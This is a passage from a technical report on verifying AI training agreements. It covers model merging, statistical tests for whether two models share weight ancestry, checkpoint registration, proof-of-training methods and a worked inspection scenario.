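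*Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for transferring weights between models of different sizes. The method runs both models on the same text and matches their units by how similarly they respond. Each unit of the small model can correspond to a weighted mixture of the large model's units. If Q_in and Q_out are the tables of these correspondences for a layer's inputs and outputs, the large model's weights W_B become Q_out W_B Q_inᵀ, which has the right size for the small model. The method then mixes these converted weights into the weights of the small model's most active units, which is still a kind of averaging.

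The best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.15, so the merged model was still mostly the small one. Merging an 8-billion-weight Llama into a 1-billion-weight model raised the smaller model's average score on Malay exam questions from 41.7% to 44.5%, and to 46.5% with further training. Most of the pairs were Llama models and may have been related. Merging Qwen into a small Llama for finance improved the average by only two points, or three with further training.

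Little of the large model's ability seems to transfer. On the Malay questions, increasing the source model from 1 billion to 32 billion weights improved the final score by only about one point. A developer who had trained the large model would benefit much more from using it directly.

### Evidence these methods leave

| Method | What the pieces must share | Training after combining | Possible evidence |
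|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Usually a partly trained checkpoint | None | Ancestry of the pieces and the average |
| Output ensemble | A vocabulary, or a way to convert between vocabularies | None | Several models answering together |
| Branch-Train-MiX | A seed checkpoint | The whole model, on all the data | Ancestry, experts' weights, the joint run |
| FlexOlmo | A frozen public model | None, or the router only | Identical frozen weights |
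| Stitching | The same kind of input | A connecting layer | Copied layers from both models |
| Cross-architecture merging | Similar responses to the same text | Optional | A result close to the small model |
| Distillation | No weights | A full run for the student | The student's compute and data, teacher logs |

Even if two language models are independent, inspectors can't rule out that the developer has a use for the pair. The developer could still run them together as an ensemble or train a student model on the outputs of both.

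The evidence may be clearer in routed models than in averaged ones. FlexOlmo's modules all carry the same frozen attention weights, so an inspector would only have to check whether they are identical. Branch-Train-MiX changes the experts during joint training, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that freezing them made hardly any difference to the average score. A model with frozen experts contains exact copies of their feed-forward weights. Joint training also has to bring all the experts together in one run. By the usual estimate, Branch-Train-MiX's joint training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 5% of the total including Llama-2's pretraining. That is half the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22, and joint training of a larger model would easily exceed the threshold.

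An ensemble needs all its member models whenever someone uses it, so inspectors could look for software that combines predictions from several models into a single answer. Finding several models on one server would be much weaker evidence of an ensemble, because ordinary providers also host many models together.

Distillation can break the line of descent completely. A student that starts from a fresh random initialisation was never a copy of any teacher, so a lineage test on its weights should class it as unrelated to them, even if all the teachers are branches of one seed checkpoint. The teachers' own weights still contain evidence of that shared origin, as would a direct average of them. If the developer instead starts the student from one of the teachers' checkpoints, the student shares an ancestor with them.

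The student's own training run is harder to hide than its ancestry, and a compute threshold applies to it directly, but the European Commission's guidelines leave the teachers' compute out of the student's total. Under the draft treaty, the developer of a large student would have to submit its training data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, nine tenths of the student's training data was generated text. Generated text alone is not suspicious, because many developers now pretrain small models by distillation from larger ones. To show that a particular group of models had produced the text, inspectors would need the records of the generation runs or the teachers themselves.

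## Testing two sets of weights for a common ancestor

Training changes a network's weights but never reorders its hidden units. Unit 7 of a seed checkpoint is still unit 7 in every branch, usually with weights that resemble the original ones. The order of units is arbitrary, so independent models have no such correspondence. This makes independent models hard to average and related models easy to recognise. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this correspondence to build a lineage test and proved how often it gives a false match.

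### The null hypothesis

The test's null hypothesis (the claim that the data may refute) is that the two models are independent, meaning that they started from separately drawn random initialisations.

The test gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that the models share ancestry, but not of how they are related. One model may be a fine-tuned copy of the other, or both may be branches of a seed checkpoint. Since the null hypothesis concerns only the initial weights, the models might even share an initialisation but no training.

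Zhu and colleagues use a symmetry in the weights to estimate how closely independent models match by chance, because training thousands of models to find out would be far too expensive. Training doesn't favour any order of a model's units, so it is exactly as likely to produce a version with the units shuffled as the original. An inspector can shuffle one model's units many times and count how often a shuffled version resembles the other model at least as closely as the original does. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 100.

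The shuffling argument holds for the usual optimisers, including Adam, but not for the networks with fixed random constants that Bürgin and colleagues studied. The test would probably flag two such networks as related even if all their trained weights started from separate random numbers.

### Matching hidden units

Shuffling is too slow for very small p-values, so the main test uses a formula:

1. Take the input weights of one layer in each model. Each row of the matrix belongs to one hidden unit.
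2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row in model A and every row in model B. It is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and 0 for rows at right angles.
3. Pair off the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This is the same assignment problem that alignment programs solve before averaging.
4. List the partners of A's units 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compute the rank correlation between that list and the original order.
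5. Convert the correlation into a p-value, and combine the p-values of all the layers.

For h units, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h(h² − 1))

where d is the difference between a unit's position in A and its partner's position in B. Suppose a layer has six units, and their partners are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5. Two units are off by one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and

r = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.943

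The next step turns r into a t statistic:

t = r × √((h − 2) / (1 − r²)) = 5.66

With h − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, the standard t distribution gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0024.

Under the null hypothesis, the order of units in one layer has nothing to do with the order in another, so each layer provides separate evidence. Fisher's method combines L layers by adding up −2 ln p and comparing the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. For two layers this simplifies to

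p = p₁p₂ × (1 − ln(p₁p₂))

Two layers with p = 0.0024 each therefore give a combined p-value of about 0.000075.

The t formula is a poor approximation for so few units. Six of the 720 possible orderings are at least this close to the original, namely the original itself and the five that swap two neighbours. The exact p-value for one layer is therefore 6/720, or 0.0083, and Fisher's method gives about 0.0007 for two layers. The approximation is very good for real models, which have many more units. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, so even a correlation of 0.03 in a single layer gives a p-value of about 0.0008.

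### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. The models fall into six families, each with its own random initialisation, which gives 69 related pairs and 141 independent ones. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 2.2 × 10^−308, roughly the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. The p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the test is valid.

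One of the related models is Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. Llama 2's two trillion tokens make up 73% of Llemma's total. When Li, Gururangan and colleagues averaged their experts, they got the best results by spending 60–70% of compute on a seed phase, the shared training before the experts split, which is slightly less than Llemma's share. The test can therefore detect common ancestry after about as much separate training as models seem to tolerate and still average well.

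The same method confirmed the origin of Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was again below 2.2 × 10^−308. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

To check for false matches, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models with 7 billion weights on the same dataset, changing only the initialisation and the order of the data. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values from the weights were between 0.64 and 0.82, so similar training did not make independent models look related. However, 18 billion tokens is a very short training run for a model of this size.

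An inspector would have to choose a cutoff. At 0.01, one in every hundred independent pairs would count as a match. Comparing 1,000 models means testing 499,500 pairs, which would produce about 5,000 false matches if nearly all of them were independent. A cutoff of 10^−12 would reduce the expected number of false matches to less than one millionth, and it would still have caught all 69 related pairs.

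### Reordered units

The simple test works only if both models keep their units in the original order. Someone can reorder a model's units after training without changing its outputs. In the six-unit example, suppose B's matching units now come in the order 4, 1, 5, 6, 2, 3. The program still pairs every unit correctly, but the correlation with the original order is −0.03, so the models look independent.

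Reordering can hide a relationship but can't create a false one. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the two models are independent and one comes from ordinary training, the p-values stay valid whatever the developer of the other model did to it.

Their robust test doesn't use the original order at all. In most recent language models, each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer has two sets of input weights, called the gate and up weights. The unit applies a fixed function σ to the gate result and multiplies it by the up result:

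unit output = σ(gate weights · x) × (up weights · x)

As far as Zhu and colleagues can tell, reordering the gate weights changes the outputs unless the up weights are reordered in the same way. The test therefore matches the units twice, once by gate weights and once by up weights, and correlates the two matchings. If the gate matching is 4, 1, 5, 6, 2, 3 and the up matching is 4, 1, 5, 6, 3, 2, their rank correlation is 0.943, the same as before the shuffle. For independent models, the two matchings should be uncorrelated.

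The robust test compares the numbers the two models produce when given the same text, rather than the weights themselves. Rotating the residual stream changes the weights but not these numbers. The test also works on models of different widths.

The drawback is that the result is no longer an exact p-value. The matchings for two independent models might agree because the models learned similar things from similar data, and no proof rules this out. In practice, the results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and those for the 69 related pairs were practically zero. But 141 pairs are too few to show that independent models would produce a result as low as one in a billion only once in a billion times.

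The robust test also survived some major changes to the models:

- **Retrained layers.** Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced its feed-forward layers one at a time with new ones of twice the width, trained from random weights to imitate the old ones. The result for the replaced layer was at most about 10^−26, and below 10^−170 for all but one of the 32 layers.
- **Pruning.** Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest further. The test identified which layers of the larger model the smaller one came from. The hidden units that Meta kept seem to come from all over the larger layers.
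- **A different feed-forward design.** GPT-2 has no gate weights, so Zhu and colleagues trained substitute layers that do. The result for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy was 3 × 10^−61, compared with 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor.

Comparing individual components can also reveal models that only partly share an ancestor. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which combines two architectures, takes some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In the first layer, the attention query weights matched with a p-value of 6 × 10^−190, while the feed-forward up weights had a p-value of 0.72. This test would suit the routed models of the previous section, which combine copied and new parts.

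### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with reordering by algebra, so they don't need to match hidden units. Let W_in be the weights that lead from the residual stream into a feed-forward layer, and W_out the weights that lead back. For a residual stream of d numbers, the product

M = W_out W_in

is a matrix with d rows and d columns. Reordering the hidden units with a matrix P turns M into W_outPᵀPW_in, which equals M because Pᵀ undoes P. Doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights also leaves M the same.

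M alone is not a good fingerprint, because independent models have something in common here. Training gives M a strong component along the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury remove this component:

R = M − (tr M / d) × I

Here tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries. R, scaled to length 1, is the layer's centred residual signature.

A small example shows why centring helps. Suppose d = 2, and M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −5) in one model and (−3, −2) and (0, −5) in an unrelated one. Their cosine similarity is 0.88. Both matrices have a diagonal sum of −8, so centring adds 4 to each diagonal entry. The rows become (1, 1) and (0, −1) in the first model and (1, −2) and (0, −1) in the second, which gives a similarity of zero. The effect is much smaller in real networks. For small GPT-2 models, centring reduced the average similarity of independent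 models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

To compare two models, the program pairs up their layers by signature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Thakur and Khoury tried this on language models with about 30 million weights, using three models as roots:

| Model compared with the root | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Same weights, rounded to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Root with a small fine-tuning update added | 0.998 |
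| Root after more training | 0.980 |
| Root with 30–70% of its weights set to zero | 0.937 |
| Student distilled from the root | 0.002 |
| Independent model | 0.003 |

Every related pair scored higher on the signature than every unrelated pair, both here and in a benchmark of simpler networks. Plain cosine similarity of the weights also separated the two groups completely, so these benchmarks were not hard. The signature showed its advantage when Thakur and Khoury reordered the units, because its score didn't change while plain similarity lost 97% of its value on the language models.

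The score doesn't come with a p-value, so an inspector has to compare it with the scores of models known to be independent. With n independent models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). In a test on public models, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against the base model, Vicuna scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same architecture scored at most 0.0004. The gap is very large, but with only seven independent models the p-value is 1/8. For a legal case, Zhu and colleagues' test would be easier to defend.

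These comparisons are between a model and its ancestor, but an inspector might have only two branches and no seed checkpoint. If each branch had drifted as far as CodeLlama, and in unrelated directions, their similarity to each other would be roughly 0.336², or 0.11, which is still hundreds of times the highest score of an independent model. Zhu and colleagues compared descendants with one another, and those pairs are among the 69 their test found.

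Merged models get partial scores. Thakur and Khoury averaged small networks with independent ones in different proportions, and copied between 4 and 16 of a network's 16 layers into an independent one. The score rose almost steadily with the original network's share (rank correlation 0.96), but it didn't show which layers were copies. An average of several branches is different because all its parents descend from the seed. Their separate changes partly cancel, so the average should resemble the seed more closely than any one branch does.

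The method works only when both models have residual connections, the same number of layers and the same width. It also fails if someone rotates the residual stream. Thakur and Khoury argue that rotating a standard model changes its outputs, because its normalisation layers contain learned scales. But the alignment methods described earlier do rotate transformers, so inspectors should not rely on this argument.

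### Tracing a model to its random initialisation

Some tests look for traces of the initial random weights in how a model responds to meaningless input. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers long strings of random tokens and recorded which token each model ranked most likely to come next. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, a single token ranked first for up to 10.2% of the strings, far more often than if all 50,000 or so tokens had ranked first equally often. The favoured token changed when the model was initialised differently.

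They trace this bias to the fixed functions in the feed-forward layers, which treat positive and negative numbers differently. This asymmetry pushes the internal representations of all inputs towards one direction, which depends on the initial weights. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens.

Training removes most of the bias but not all of it. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, found a correlation of about 0.006 between the preferences of an untrained model and those of its trained descendants. With 10,000 random inputs, chance often produces a correlation that large for any one token. Their test therefore pools many outputs:

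1. Give both models the same random inputs.
2. For each model, list the outputs with the most extreme average values, and keep those on both lists.
3. For each of these outputs, compute the rank correlation between the two models across all the inputs.
4. Test whether the correlations are higher than those between tables of random numbers.

Li, Tong and colleagues tried this on 12-layer models trained on about 10 billion tokens. Comparing each trained model with its own initialisation gave p-values between 4 × 10^−10 and 0.003. Comparing it with the initialisations of other models trained on the same data in the same order gave p-values between 0.035 and 0.49.

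Longer training weakens the evidence. Among the descendants of Llama 2, the p-value was about 10^−100 for a model trained on 1.8 billion further tokens, 0.0005 for one trained on 48 billion, and 0.002 for CodeLlama. CodeLlama's result passes the paper's cutoff of 0.01 but would fail the much stricter cutoff needed to compare thousands of models. A test that matches hidden units gave a p-value below 10^−307 for CodeLlama and Llama 2.

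Any two branches of a seed checkpoint also share an initialisation, so these tests might still work on branches that separated very early. The conference version of *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that most evaluations of lineage tests use fine-tuned models, where detection is much easier, and may create a false sense of safety.

### HuRef and the choice of cutoff

Both groups compared their test with HuRef, an earlier method by Zeng and colleagues that gives two similarity scores. PCS is the cosine similarity of all the weights. ICS is the cosine similarity of products of weight matrices, in which simple reorderings cancel, much as they do in M. HuRef gives no p-values, and Zhu and colleagues found other changes that make it fail.

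The choice of cutoff can change whether two models count as related, even when the evidence is the same. Li, Tong and colleagues required a score above 0.8, so they didn't count CodeLlama as related to Llama 2, its actual ancestor. The pair had a PCS of 0.69 and an ICS of 0.34. Thakur and Khoury also gave the pair a score of 0.34, but they counted it as a clear match because independent models scored almost zero.

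An experiment with a small model shows the same problem. Li, Tong and colleagues trained the model on web text and then on computer code, which lowered its ICS against its ancestor to 0.12. An independent model trained in the same two stages scored 0.03. Both scores are below 0.8, but a cutoff based on independent models might have separated them. Another method, REEF, compares how two models represent the same inputs internally. No cutoff would have worked for REEF, because it gave the independent model a higher score (0.58) than the descendant (0.56). Its scores apparently reflect similar training data as well as ancestry.

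### Tests that need only outputs

If inspectors can query a model but can't obtain its weights, they have to rely on its outputs. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models 250 prompts such as "The capital of France is" and listed each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. The similarity of two lists is the number of tokens on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with 10 tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33.

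| Relationship | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Independent models, identical training data | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 |

The independent models in the top row are Pythia models of different sizes, so they can't share weights, yet they scored higher than models that descend from each other. Correcting for shared vocabulary narrowed the gap to 0.35 versus 0.33 but did not reverse it. A high score may therefore show only that two developers used the same data.

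Wu and colleagues took these lists from a point two layers before the end of each model, which requires access to its internals. The final outputs separated model families slightly better. When they searched for the base model of each of five distilled DeepSeek models, the correct one always ranked in the top two of 33 candidates but ranked first only once. They recommend using the method to narrow down candidates, not as proof.

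Other experiments point to training data as the main influence on outputs. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a classifier trained to tell web datasets apart could identify which of them a language model had learned from. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025), a classifier traced text to the right one of six public models 85% of the time. For three models trained on the same data from different random seeds, accuracy was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing.

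Comparing outputs can also make closely related models look unrelated. By Zhu and colleagues' measure, Llama 2's predictions differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of the original Llama, which Meta trained independently. Researchers are still developing output-based tests, and *DistDNA* and *SetPrint* both appeared in November 2026. But if an inspector has the weights, comparing outputs is a poor substitute for comparing the weights themselves.

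### What each test survives

| Test | Needs | Changes it has survived | Basis for the rate of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit matching | Weights, same architecture | 750 billion tokens of further training | Proof |
| Robust unit matching | Weights and some text | Further training, reordering, pruning, retrained layers | 141 independent pairs |
| Centred residual signature | Weights, same depth and width | Further training, reordering, rescaling, pruning, rounding | A few independent models |
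| Initialisation test | Running both models on random inputs | Further training, including on very different data | Simulated random numbers |
| Token overlap | Likely next tokens | Rounding to 8 bits | Unreliable if models share data |

The tests in this table cover a limited range of models. The largest have 70 billion weights, and most have 7 billion or fewer, while the biggest models now have over a trillion. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which the experts can change places as well as the hidden units. Unit matching should be more sensitive on larger models because they have more units to compare, but the tests have not shown this.

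The tests are also less proven for models that branched very early. Llama 2's training makes up at least 73% of the total training of each descendant discussed here, whereas the four branches in the European example shared only a third of theirs. Speck and Shepard's copies of GPT-2, which separated after 2% of training, stayed much closer together than unrelated models, but they also trained on almost identical data after separating. Branches that trained for trillions of tokens on different data could drift much further apart. A developer also has less reason to branch that early, because averaging has worked best after a long seed phase.

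There is little evidence on merges with many parents. Thakur and Khoury's merges had only two parents each. *SeedPrints* scored nearly perfectly on LeafBench, a benchmark of 696 model pairs that includes merged models, but that result doesn't show how the test would handle an average of many long branches. Inspectors who found only the finished average would also have to decide what to compare it with.

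The most serious uncertainty is whether a determined developer could hide a shared ancestor. Zhu and colleagues describe the adversary in their retraining experiment as only somewhat strong, and point out that nobody can list every change to a model's weights that preserves its outputs. In one of Thakur and Khoury's experiments, a deliberate attempt to hide a small network's ancestry lowered its score to that of an independent network and raised its loss by only 1.5%. How much performance a large language model would lose is unknown. A match from unit matching is therefore strong evidence of a common ancestor, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence of independence, especially if the developer had time to prepare for the inspection.

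## Declaring a seed checkpoint and checking the declaration

If developers had to register every seed checkpoint before branching from it, an unexpected match in a lineage test would mean someone's record was false or incomplete. None of the main verification proposals includes such a register, so the scheme below is new, though most of its parts come from published work on checking how a developer trained a model.

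### What the developer would register

Before making any copies, the developer would file a record with:

- a cryptographic hash of the seed checkpoint, including the optimiser's state
- the architecture and the tokeniser
- the compute used so far, and whether that training began from a random initialisation or from an earlier registered checkpoint
- every branch, with its owner, its location and its planned compute

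When a branch finishes, the developer adds a hash of its final weights. The developer also adds an entry for each merge, listing the parents and their coefficients. A regulator could then add up the compute of the whole family and count the seed phase only once.

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, however large the file is. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a file of weights from its hash. The developer can therefore publish the hash and keep the checkpoint secret. If inspectors later ask for the checkpoint, they can hash the file they receive to check whether it is the registered one. The rules would have to fix a file format, because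 the same weights saved in another format give a different hash.

The hash can't be used to recognise a branch, because one training step changes nearly all the weights and produces a completely different hash. Thakur and Khoury list hashes among the methods that fail after any change to a model. Recognising the branch requires a lineage test, and the dated hash then shows which of the two models came first.

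### Checking that a run began from scratch

A developer could leave the seed checkpoint off the register and claim that each branch started from its own random initialisation. To catch this, inspectors need evidence about the start of the run.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints saved along the way. The chips' built-in software would also save part of the weights in memory at random moments and record a hash of that snapshot. Inspectors who later examine a chip could demand the transcript of the training run that produced the snapshot.

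One trick Shavit considers is reporting a long training run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the final weights of the one before. He proposes requiring every run to generate its initial weights from a short random seed with a known random number generator, so that inspectors can regenerate them. A 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different sets of weights, a tiny fraction of the possible settings for a model with 100 billion weights, so there is no realistic chance that one of them would be a trained model.

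Read literally, this rule would forbid all branching and ordinary fine-tuning. A register would also allow training to start from a checkpoint whose hash is already on file and whose own record goes back to a random initialisation.

The rest of the transcript needs checking as well. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the first of each pair on the recorded data, and see whether they arrive close to the second. They can't expect an exact match, because small hardware differences make repeated runs drift apart. A suitable measure is

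error = distance between the retrained and reported endpoints / average distance travelled from the start

If both versions moved the weights by about 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%.

Researchers showed in 2022 that a false proof-of-learning transcript could pass the original checks. The method's test of whether the initial weights look random is loose enough to accept weights chosen for a purpose, and artificial training data can steer a run towards a chosen result. The method was also meant to stop forgeries that take less compute than the original training. A developer hiding a seed phase already has the true transcript and might be willing to use more compute than that to make a false one.

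### Tying the initial weights to the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, removed much of this freedom. In their method, proof-of-training-data, the developer can't choose the random seed directly. It comes from the dataset:

random seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, the d's are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number the developer picks. The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes both completely, so nobody can design examples to push the weights in a particular direction at a particular step. Inspectors need only the hashes of the examples to regenerate the initial weights.

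Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to check the checkpoints in between. A language model briefly predicts the texts it has just trained on better than other texts. They measure this for a text d as

memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

In their GPT-2 runs of about 8.8 billion tokens, the effect was strongest at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the text, and then faded. If someone splices two runs together, the later checkpoints show no memorisation of the earlier data, and the weights jump at the join. A branch from a hidden seed checkpoint would have such a join at the beginning, between the claimed random initialisation and the first real checkpoint.

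The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when inspectors sample 1% of the data, and retraining any segments takes more. They miss small amounts of data added in a few places. They also don't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training, so the developer can't hash the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues tested models of up to 1 billion weights. They call the method an opening proposal and offer no proof that it withstands new attacks.

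They do extend it to datasets that arrive one after another. The developer derives a new random seed for each dataset and continues from the current weights. This approach would suit a registered branch well, since a branch is a new dataset applied to existing weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these checks require someone to handle the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would avoid this. For example, it could prove that a hidden file has a certain hash and that a specified calculation on the file gives the stated result.

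Existing systems are far too slow to prove a whole training run. The fastest takes up to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a large training run needs millions of passes in both directions. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could be practical. It works roughly like this:

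1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights, and proves that the run starts from them.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of selected intermediate results, while a separate device hashes the traffic between machines.
3. An auditor picks a step. The developer repeats it and feeds the intermediate results into a program that produces the proof.
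4. The program checks that these results match the published hashes, and then checks a random sample of the arithmetic.

Most of the saving comes from the program never having to repeat the training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated overhead for the developer is 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this overhead comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time, which added 1.6–8.2% on a 7-billion-weight model running on eight chips. The estimate for the large model leaves out the cost of producing the proofs.

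Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years and list thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, so it wouldn't cover much of how developers now build their largest models. The developer also has to store 810 gigabytes for each copy of the weights, which comes to 81 terabytes for the last 100 steps.

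For a seed checkpoint, the proof about the start of the run matters most. If the developer has to commit to a hash of the initial weights, inspectors can compare it with the register. An unregistered starting point would also have to pass Shavit's test for random initial weights.

### Comparing weights without disclosing them

The checks differ greatly in how much access they need:

| Check | What inspectors need | What it can show | Readiness |
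|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The registered hash and the file | The file hasn't changed | Routine |
| Lineage test | Weights of two branches, or of one branch and the seed | A common ancestor | Works on public models |
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, data, code and similar chips | One checkpoint led to the next | Known to be open to forgery |
| Proof-of-training-data | The same, plus a hash of every example | The run began at random weights and used the stated data | Tested on small models |
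| Zero-knowledge proof | Published hashes, proofs and network records | The developer followed the stated procedure | Design only |
| Chip snapshots | Sampled chips with special built-in software | A chip took part in an unreported run | Needs new chip software |

If the branches belong to two companies, the lineage test requires both to submit their weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. But the test takes very little computing. By Thakur and Khoury's formula, comparing two models with 100 billion weights would take on the order of 10^15 operations, which a single modern AI chip could do in about a second. Checking the transcript of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run at Choi and colleagues' rate of 1.3% would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. A facility built only for lineage tests could therefore be small.

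Shavit suggests using a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer brings the files, the cluster checks them against the hashes and runs the agreed test, and only the result, "passed" or "failed", leaves the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how rivals might share such a site. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the developer's side controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches people on their way out. If two companies were involved, each would also need assurance that the other couldn't see its weights. Building these clusters requires no scientific breakthrough, but Baker and colleagues list it among the tasks still to be done.

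Confidential computing does something similar inside a chip. The chip encrypts the data so that the chip's owner can't read it, runs only a program that all parties have approved, and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief for policymakers, describes it as already usable for some checks but unlikely to be secure against every government. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about current chips, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies.

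Cryptography could in principle replace the shared building. Shavit notes in passing that standard tools can prove the distance between two vectors of weights when the inspector has only their hashes. That is almost a lineage test. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, then

cosine similarity = 1 − distance² / 2

A distance of 0.6 gives a similarity of 0.82, while unrelated models would be about 1.41 apart and have a similarity near zero. But reordering the hidden units would spoil this comparison. The developer would instead have to prove the distance between signatures like Thakur and Khoury's, and prove that those signatures came from the hashed weights. Shavit was considering two checkpoints held by one developer. Two companies that won't show each other their weights would need a joint calculation on encrypted inputs, and nobody seems to have built one for lineage tests.

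A simpler way to limit disclosure is to reveal only one layer. The developer hashes each layer separately, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and registers it. This is a Merkle tree, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for weights and data. In a model with 64 layers, the developer can prove that a layer belongs to the registered model by showing the layer and six hashes. Inspectors could choose the layer after registration and run the unit-matching test on it alone. In tests on public models, a single layer has been enough to identify a relative.

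### An inspection from declaration to result

Suppose two companies each register a finished model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Both report a random initialisation, with different random seeds, and neither lists a seed checkpoint. In fact, both started from the same hidden checkpoint, which had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and each then trained for another 3 × 10^24. Here is how an inspection might go:

1. **Files.** Both companies bring their final weights to the secure facility. The hashes match the register, so these are the declared models.
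2. **Lineage.** The facility runs the unit-matching test and gets a p-value below 10^−300, far below the cutoff of 10^−12, so the two models are related.
3. **Contradiction.** At least one declaration must be false. It could be both, or one company might have trained from scratch while the other continued from a copy of its checkpoint.
4. **Transcripts.** Inspectors regenerate each company's initial weights from the registered random seed and retrain the first segment. Neither run arrives anywhere near its first reported checkpoint.
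5. **Earlier checkpoints.** The facility compares pairs of checkpoints from earlier in the two runs. The similarity rises towards the point where the branches split, because each branch has drifted less by then.
6. **Total.** The inspectors ask for the missing checkpoint and its history. Counted once, the seed and the two branches add up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The sixth step depends on the companies' cooperation, since the lineage test can't recover the seed checkpoint or measure the compute used to train it. A refusal would still be informative. Shavit compares it to refusing a financial audit, which would be a sign of guilt.

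Even if the common ancestor were a published model that anyone could download, both companies would have declared a false starting point. The false declarations alone would not establish whether the companies were working together.

### When one branch is never presented

Suppose that the first company registers the seed checkpoint and its own branch honestly, while the second branch trains at an undeclared site. The inspectors correctly find that the hashes match, the seed phase began from a random initialisation, the retrained segments agree with the transcript, and the lineage test links the registered branch to its seed. They still have no evidence of the second branch, because they can use a transcript to verify a reported run but not to establish that the developer has reported every run.

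The missing branch may also be small. At Shavit's assumed speed of 10^15 operations per second, 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 35,000 days, or 95 chips a year. At half that speed, which is closer to what developers achieve, finishing in a year would take about 190 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the methods probably wouldn't cover this one. But Baker and colleagues warn that smaller violations can combine into a large one, and suggest lowering the limits for individual checks to allow for this.

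Random chip inspections offer a better chance. If inspectors find a weight snapshot with no matching transcript, they have found an unreported run, so Shavit wants transcripts for small runs as well as large ones. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world with 90% probability. This assumes a stock of 10 million chips and 1,000 chip inspections per person each year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same formula, finding one particular branch of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 770 inspectors. This works only for chips that have the logging software and appear in an ownership register, and many existing chips would meet neither condition.

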